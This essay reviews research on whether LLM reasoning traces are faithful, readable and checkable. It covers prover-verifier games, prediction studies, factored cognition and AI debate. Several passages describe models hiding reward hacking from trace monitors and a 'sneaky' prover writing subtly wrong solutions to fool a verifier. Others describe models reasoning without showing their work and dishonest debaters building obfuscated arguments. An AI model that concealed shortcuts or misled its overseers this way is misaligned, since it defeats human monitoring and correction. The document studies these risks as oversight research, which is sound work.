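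Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something drew people towards the wrong sentences.

Readers in the study of six layouts agreed only weakly about which step was the key one, but readers in this study often agreed. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence. The paper's summary gives the majority's accuracy on these high-agreement questions as 42%, but its results section gives 40%. Only 40% fits 25 questions, since it equals ten correct answers and 42% would equal ten and a half. Ten correct answers is weak evidence of skill, because someone choosing at random would get ten or more right about 7% of the time.

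### What counts as influence

People may have understood the arguments despite the low score. Deleting a filler sentence can change what a model writes next without affecting the argument, and several of the questions with high agreement seem to be examples of this.

| Target sentence | What most people chose | What had influenced it | How the target began without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is that right?" (after finding that 16 glasses cost $64) | The discounted price is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
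| Does restarting a download lose the progress so far? | The download has to restart from the beginning | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep | A plan to find Charleston's number first |
| 16 ÷ 4 = 4 dancers take jazz | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same sentence | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." |

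In the first example, "Okay, let's see" has nothing to do with the price of glasses, but deleting it made the model skip a check and go straight to the total. Most readers instead chose a calculation that the $64 does depend on, which counted as a wrong answer. In the second example, the model seems to have just written the missing phrase at the next opportunity.

The sheep example has a different problem. The trace gives the relationship between Charleston and Seattle twice, so deleting one copy leaves the other, and the test finds no influence from a fact the argument needs. Even in the last example, where most readers were right, deleting the sentence changed only how the model worked out a quarter of 16.

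People in the experiment could not predict how a deletion would affect the next sentence, even with a hint. This is a good reason not to assume that a trace shows which parts influenced which. It is much weaker evidence about whether people understood the arithmetic, since a reader can see what supports a line without knowing what would change its wording.

A test closer to the argument would change a number instead of deleting a sentence. For example, researchers could change line 4 to say that James runs 190 metres each time, then ask readers to predict whether the model would write 570 in line 5 or go back to the problem and write 540. A wrong prediction would be harder to attribute to filler in the explanation.

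### Traces for training and traces for reading

People may misjudge traces partly because the traces aren't written for readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that are best for training a model are also the easiest for people to understand. They used questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. Each question came with a list of facts, one or two of which were usually enough to answer it.

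They trained four small models on four types of trace, always with the correct answer attached:

- **R1 traces**, the full text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summaries** of those traces in under 100 words, by another model, GPT-4o-mini.
- **Explanations** that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer.
- **Program-written traces**, in which an ordinary program picked out the relevant facts, so that every step was certain to be correct.

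R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program-written traces were among the worst for training, along with a set of deliberately incorrect ones. Readers' ratings went nearly the other way. Twenty-five people saw each type and rated it from 1 to 5:

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
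| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of 25 whole-number ratings could not be 4.65.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. The training results partly support this, since a text that helps a model learn can be tiresome to read, and making it more pleasant may make it less useful for training. But the questions were easy, the models were small, and people rated their own understanding without being tested on it.

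One rating gives reason to be wary of readers' impressions. People gave the program-written traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, more than they gave the summaries or the explanations. The program had assembled those traces from the list of facts. They showed clearly why the answer was right, and readers took them as an account of what the model had done.

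### What a trace can leave out

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning defends B without mentioning the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful.

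This test works only when the cue changes a model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. If a model ignores the professor, researchers can't tell whether its explanation would have mentioned the influence. Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic said in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning.

Training can also make a trace less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at what happened to reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A model asked to write a program might write one that just prints the answers the tests expect.

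During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, but anyone reading the traces would have thought that the model was improving, because words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in them. The share of shortcuts that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The traces still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so part of the 61% fall probably came from saying less about each one. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of reward hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google based this on one small run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, in general, a shortcut mentioned in a trace is good evidence that the model considered it, but a trace that mentions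 none is poor evidence that the model took none, especially if training has put pressure on the reasoning.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

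The measure is called precision. For each explanation, take the related questions that it seems to settle. Then

precision = the share of those questions on which the model answers as the reader expects.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that bacon sandwiches might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

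Steps that GPT-4 wrote before its answer were no better for prediction than explanations it wrote afterwards. The steps had a precision of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the later explanations. This is surprising if we think of the steps as how the model reached its answer, since an explanation written afterwards can't have helped produce it. How plausible people found an explanation was also almost unrelated to its precision, with a correlation of about 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

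A precision of 80% may not mean that the explanations helped, because people might predict many of the answers without them. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) first shows the predictor the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then adds the explanation, so any improvement should come from it.

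Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They had instructions to predict what the model would say and not what they believed themselves. The new questions differed from the originals in several ways:

| How the new question differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
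|---|---|---|
| It included extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| A language model wrote it (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| **All questions** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points, or about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase may have come from considering each question a second time. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand the model's behaviour, but their results with people offer only slight support for this.

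The participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one person used a passage about American school lunch programmes to predict an answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. An explanation didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation never discussed. Explanations also sometimes misled people. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

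### Better results when models make the predictions

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task a model decides from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, then judges a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. Five other models tried to predict the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

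gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. By this measure, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users.

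This is evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour. It is less clear how much of that information comes from a model's access to its own workings. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The difference was consistent across all five families of models, which supports Mayne and colleagues' claim that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack.

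Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, and the stated principle did not explain the second choice. Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of any subject, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

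People may not gain as much from explanations as the five predictors did. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models as predictors. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, but by two points for people. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

All these experiments used questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of how a model summarises news might let a reader predict that the next summary will mention the main event, but could not let them predict the summary's exact words.

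### When an unfaithful explanation is enough

A reader can learn why an answer is right from an explanation that is wrong about how the model got it, as with the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Even if the model had recalled 540 rather than calculated it, a reader could check the five lines about James against the problem and learn why he runs that far.

This works because the reasons are sound and the reader can confirm that they are enough. A model's explanation of a heart disease prediction, by contrast, might mention chest pain and a normal resting heart trace. Both are relevant, but a doctor may not be able to tell whether they justify the prediction, and so may accept it partly because the model appears to have used the right evidence. If the prediction depended on the patient's age instead, that trust is misplaced, and the doctor may also wrongly guess what the model will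 predict for the next patient.

The bacon sandwich example falls in between. GPT-4 did not apply its explanation to pork belly, but a reader could still look up how common pork is in Morocco and learn something true about Casablanca from that explanation. The contradiction between the two answers is a reason to check, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping readers understand it. Chen and colleagues note that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are a perfectly faithful account of it but almost useless to a reader. MYCIN's printed rules were also faithful, but students couldn't learn the reasons behind them.

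A sound explanation can hide a model's bias if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. A lender's model might refuse a woman a loan with an explanation that would satisfy any bank, even if it would have approved the same application from a man. Someone checking for bias can find this out by changing the applicant's sex and running the model again, without reading the explanation.

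## Training a model to write solutions people can check

Few people can rerun a lender's model on a changed application. Most have only the written explanation, so it matters a lot how easy that explanation is to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, and found that people could check them more easily too. But the large model solved fewer problems than when they trained it only to get the right answer.

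### How the training works

The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The researchers used school arithmetic problems with known answers, half for each model. Each round of training has two phases:

1. **Training the verifier.** The small model reads correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
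2. **Training the prover.** The large model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The next verifier starts afresh and trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so a trick that fooled the last verifier is less likely to work again.

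To set the reward, the researchers compare several solutions to the same problem. Write *v* for a solution's score minus the group's average. A solution with *v* of 0 or less earns −1, and the others earn:

| Role | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *v* | −*v* |
| Sneaky | −*v* | *v* |

Suppose three solutions in the helpful role score 5, 3.5 and 0.5. The average is 3, so their values of *v* are 2, 0.5 and −2.5. The first earns 2 if it is correct. The second earns −0.5 if it is wrong, which is still more than the −1 the third earns if it is correct. This reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being right, which may be partly why the prover solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles then developed such different styles that a verifier could tell them apart without checking the arithmetic.

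The sneaky solutions became much subtler over the rounds. An early one, for a problem about how many glasses of lemonade remain unsold, rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons and has each of them pay $100, when they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

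### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, with no paper, calculator or feedback on their judgements. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements.

Training for correctness alone made the solutions longer, because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where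 checking is most useful.

With checkability training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The training also made more of the solutions correct. People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

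The researchers call the loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the checkable prover's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. OpenAI reports that the checkable prover kept half of the other prover's improvement, which would mean the starting model's accuracy was about 40%.

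A loss of accuracy this large could cancel the benefit to a reader. Suppose people miss 40% of the wrong answers from the more accurate prover and 20% of those from the checkable one. In 100 problems, the first prover gets 20 wrong and the second gets 40 wrong, so people accept eight wrong answers either way. The checkable prover also gives them 20 fewer right answers. These miss rates are invented, but the example shows that checkability training is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy slightly or improves people's judgement a lot.

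### Easy to check or easy to understand

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by having people check solutions under time pressure, which they describe as only one of many ways to measure it. A solution can be easy to check quickly without helping anyone understand the problem. Suppose a farm has 20 animals, all chickens or cows, with 56 legs in total. How many are cows?

- **Easy to check.** There are 8 cows and 12 chickens. That makes 8 + 12 = 20 animals and 8 × 4 + 12 × 2 = 56 legs.
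- **Easy to understand.** If all the animals were chickens, they would have two legs each. Any further legs must belong to cows, and each cow accounts for two of them. So there are 8 cows.

A reader can confirm the first solution in seconds, but it doesn't help them find the answer for 60 legs. The second explains how to solve any problem of this kind but leaves out the arithmetic. If the farm had 3,487 animals and 9,322 legs, a contractor with 45 seconds and no paper could understand the argument and still not notice that an answer of 1,147 cows should have been 1,174.

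A good solution would include both the idea and the arithmetic. But a verifier that only learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones doesn't directly reward the prover for including the idea. Also, none of the contractors had to solve a changed problem.

### Whether current traces are readable

In the 2024 experiment, people judged the same text the model used to work out its answer. Reasoning models now do that work in a separate trace, which developers train mainly to produce correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues' results therefore suggest that traces could become unreadable.

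A contributor to the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The contributor thinks o3's style drifted because nothing encouraged it to write like a person. Another possibility raised there is that such text resembles private notes, which are useful to their writer but illegible to others.

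Strings like this may be rare. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces from five models on difficult problems. It gave each trace up to four points each for legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning the user would need). The models averaged 97% to 99.9% of the available points for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage.

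These scores don't show that ordinary readers could follow the traces. The researchers rated only traces that led to correct answers, and a long or confused trace could still get full marks. The rater was also a strong model. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but its solutions were hard to read, so a high score from a strong model is poor evidence that people can follow a solution.

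In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) got different results with weaker models. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models, gave two small models steadily longer portions of each trace, starting from its beginning, and had them finish the problem. A trace's score was how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all the portions. Because a trace could score well just by stating the answer early, the researchers also scored only the portions before the answer appeared, and the rankings stayed similar.

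The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems, but its traces ranked eleventh of twelve for usefulness to weaker models. Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7% for legibility. Its traces may be easy for a strong reader to follow but leave out steps that a weaker one needs. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against usefulness to weaker models, but the correlation is modest (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for usefulness.

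On mathematics problems, small models were also better at judging whether a trace was correct when it came from a highly ranked model. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because checking the traces required facts that the small models didn't know. The researchers also tested three reward models, which score text during training, and found almost no relationship between their scores and a trace's usefulness. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to encourage traces that weaker readers can use.

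No people read the traces in this study, and people might rank them differently. Longer traces tended to help the small models, but some people who saw full traces beside law school admission questions found the length a burden.

The text meant for users can become harder to read as well. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for wording that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"). They translated models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but makes the wording more ordinary. Most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could usually have said the same thing more plainly.

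Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards packing more information into fewer words. To test this, they trained a model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent wordings, including in constructions it had not practised, and its language became less like people's. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, training for correctness alone made solutions longer, so text can become harder to read whether it gets longer or shorter. The trend can also reverse, as Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer difficult features than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the study does not show why.

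### Training the trace or writing a separate explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested a way to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions. One model would solve the problem without having to make its working readable, and a second would turn that working into a solution people can check. Kim and Lee built a version of this by first training a solver only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer.

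| Model | Accuracy on school arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. But the models were small and old. The single model also could not work through the problem before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain part of its low score. They did not test the solutions on people.

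Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because its answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases. Matching the answer is a much weaker standard than showing how the solver reached it. If the solver guessed that the farm had 8 cows, the translator could still write a sound derivation, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the solver can solve such problems.

The main argument for making the trace itself readable is that a reader would see the model's working instead of another model's reconstruction of it, so a gap in the reasoning would be less likely to disappear in the rewriting. But a readable trace may not explain the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of openly available models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal influence on the answers to mathematics questions.

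Training the trace could also make it less informative. Kirchner and colleagues warned in 2024 that this training might encourage a model to hide its intentions. In Google's later training run, the traces mentioned fewer shortcuts while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased, which makes the warning more credible. A reward for clear writing differs from a penalty for mentioning a shortcut, but a verifier might well give a lower score to a solution that admits to a guess, and the prover would then learn to leave the admission out.

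A gentler approach is to train a model on examples of readable reasoning. A commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests that Claude's reasoning traces look fairly natural partly because Anthropic trained recent models on text from earlier models with readable traces. This is an outsider's guess, and it does not show whether the traces are also more faithful.

Developers can't get a readable trace simply by asking for one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes models' limited control over their traces as reassuring for safety, since a model that can't shape its trace on request should be less able to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase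 that control.

Leaving the trace alone doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful. In the same study, OpenAI researchers found that better base models and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down, and they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. A translator can make an answer checkable even when the trace is short, but it can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

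A separate explanation seems the better choice for users who want to check or understand an answer. It reduced accuracy only slightly in the one small test so far, and it puts no training pressure on the trace, which developers can keep for people investigating the model. Developers can also help those people without changing the trace's text, as *ReTrace* does with its labelled phases.

The greatest risk is that a translator will write a convincing case for a wrong answer, since it must keep the solver's answer and usually can't verify it. Kim and Lee tried to limit this by penalising the translator during training when it made a wrong answer unusually convincing. To test whether the penalty is enough, researchers could show people the same answers with the solver's original working, an ordinary summary or the translator's version, and count how many wrong answers they accept with each.

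## Dividing an argument among people who never see the whole

Kirchner and colleagues' contractors could judge a whole solution in 45 seconds, but some arguments are too long for anyone to read. One proposal is to divide them among many people. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, is named after the method of breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In its strictest form, each person sees only one part, so someone helping with a physics problem need not know that it is about physics.

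The proposal depends on people being able to verify an argument by following its steps, without grasping the whole. If a hundred people each correctly confirm one step, and the steps together establish the conclusion, then the conclusion is true even if none of those people could name the main idea. The method can fail if people misjudge the steps, or if something that matters isn't in any of them.

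### Ten minutes each

An early test divided the work by time. In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relays on problems from Project Euler, a collection of math puzzles solved with code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor before a new player took over. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

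A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays took 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so a shortage of time is only part of the explanation. However, 15 of the problems never had more than five players.

One player remembers opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when someone earlier had set a task that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to hand over as separate tasks. The longest relay had 41 players and failed with a one-line bug still in the code, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program.

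The relay had no comparison group, and players could read everything if they were quick enough. Ought also tried dividing questions into parts. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In later experiments, judges with limited information had to choose between answers from an honest expert and a malicious one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the method did not yet work reliably, and that giving people rules and feedback was not enough to produce good strategies.

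### Judging one step of a film review

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought set a simpler task. An employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second person who knew the review added quotations against it. The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. An argument passed only if every step passed.

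The arguments with subclaims had about four steps each, and seven or eight people judged each step. Ought also tested the claims by themselves and with quotations but no subclaims.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

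These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With a different pass mark, the arguments with subclaims led to 21 mistakes in 49 cases, so the method was right 57% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. It is unclear whether subclaims improved on quotations alone.

Ought's examples of failures are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quoted passages, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "slumming brats". He meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 of them.

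Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was glad because of its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted under the second pass mark. Park and colleagues' readers also found omissions the hardest fault to notice, even though they could see the whole piece of reasoning.

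### How errors add up over a hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 sound steps and a judge gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging them all correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A correct argument would therefore fail 63% of the time. An argument with one bad step would pass only about 0.4% of the time, because the judge would have to miss that step and raise no false alarm about the other 99. When every step must pass, making an argument longer mainly leads people to reject true conclusions.

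Ought's results follow the same pattern, with 14 of 24 true claims rejected and only one of 25 false claims accepted. If each step of a true argument was equally likely to pass, a 42% acceptance rate for four-step arguments means that each step passed about 80% of the time. At that rate, a true 20-step argument would pass about 1% of the time. Some rejections were due to badly built arguments, so better preparation would help.

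Asking several people about each step helps a great deal, provided their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about 0.03% of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

| Judges per step, deciding by majority | All of 100 steps judged correctly | All of 1,000 steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 97% | 74% |
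| 5 | 99.9% | 99% |

But some steps mislead everyone. If one step in 200 does, adding judges cannot raise the chance of getting all 100 steps right above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the judges share all their errors, that chance stays at 37%. The quotations about kids and brats probably misled people in this way, since every judge of that step saw the same few words. Judging steps in isolation may make shared errors more common, because no judge has read the part of the review that would correct them.

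### When nobody can find the faulty step

Paying five people to judge every step is impossible if an argument has billions of steps. In a proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to one small claim, which a person then judges. This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

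Someone can know that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. For example, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves 1 for any odd prime *p*. Dividing 2¹⁴, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and showing this doesn't require finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can use a similar test to show that a 617-digit number is not prime, even if nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could say that this number is prime, split the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and a claim picked at random will almost certainly be true.

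Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this trick. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that an honest person might make and that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and splits each of those two parts in the same way. After six rounds there are 64 parts, each about 98% likely to be sound.

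An honest debater who cannot locate the flaw in a long argument can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who examines a few steps will usually find nothing wrong in either case. The honest debater may know from long experience of similar problems that the answer is wrong, but a judge who looks only at steps cannot use that knowledge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws.

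### A reply that needs robust arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to the size of the error.

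Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 99%. Alice can't tell where he is wrong, so she can expect to gain almost nothing.

The trouble is that Bob can do the same when Alice is honest. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, he can still say 99% for each. Treated as independent, his figures make the conclusion only 37% likely, yet he is off by just one point on whichever subclaim she picks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, in which small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

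probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to sink it. Now suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is only that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn it. That is a quarter of them, which makes ρ equal to 4.

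Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. If her argument is true but unstable, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. That is reasonable for drug studies, though it would rule out most long chains of deduction.

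In a later protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim to check. If Alice is lying when she says that most of the 90 studies support her, ten random checks among the 60 she counts will find a bad one about 96% of the time. If she had claimed 50 studies out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and ten checks would find it only 20% of the time. Both protocols need arguments to be stable in this way, but the new one's guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one's held only on average.

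Both protocols treat the person's final judgement as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for mistakes in people's checks and states its guarantees in terms of how often those mistakes occur.

Nobody seems to have tested prover-estimator debate with human judges. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play Alice and Bob on reading questions and had stronger models judge the final subclaims. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, but models this small may just be poor at dividing arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose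 from 41.3% to 57.6% after an ordinary debate.

### Exact rules and missing context

One bad inference can ruin a formal proof, but checking it in parts still works. A person who made one mistake in every million lines would make about 17 in the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Lean proof. Lean's kernel applies the same exact rules every time, so it doesn't make occasional slips that accumulate with length. A fault in the kernel could affect the checking of every part, which is why it was worth using separately written checkers too.

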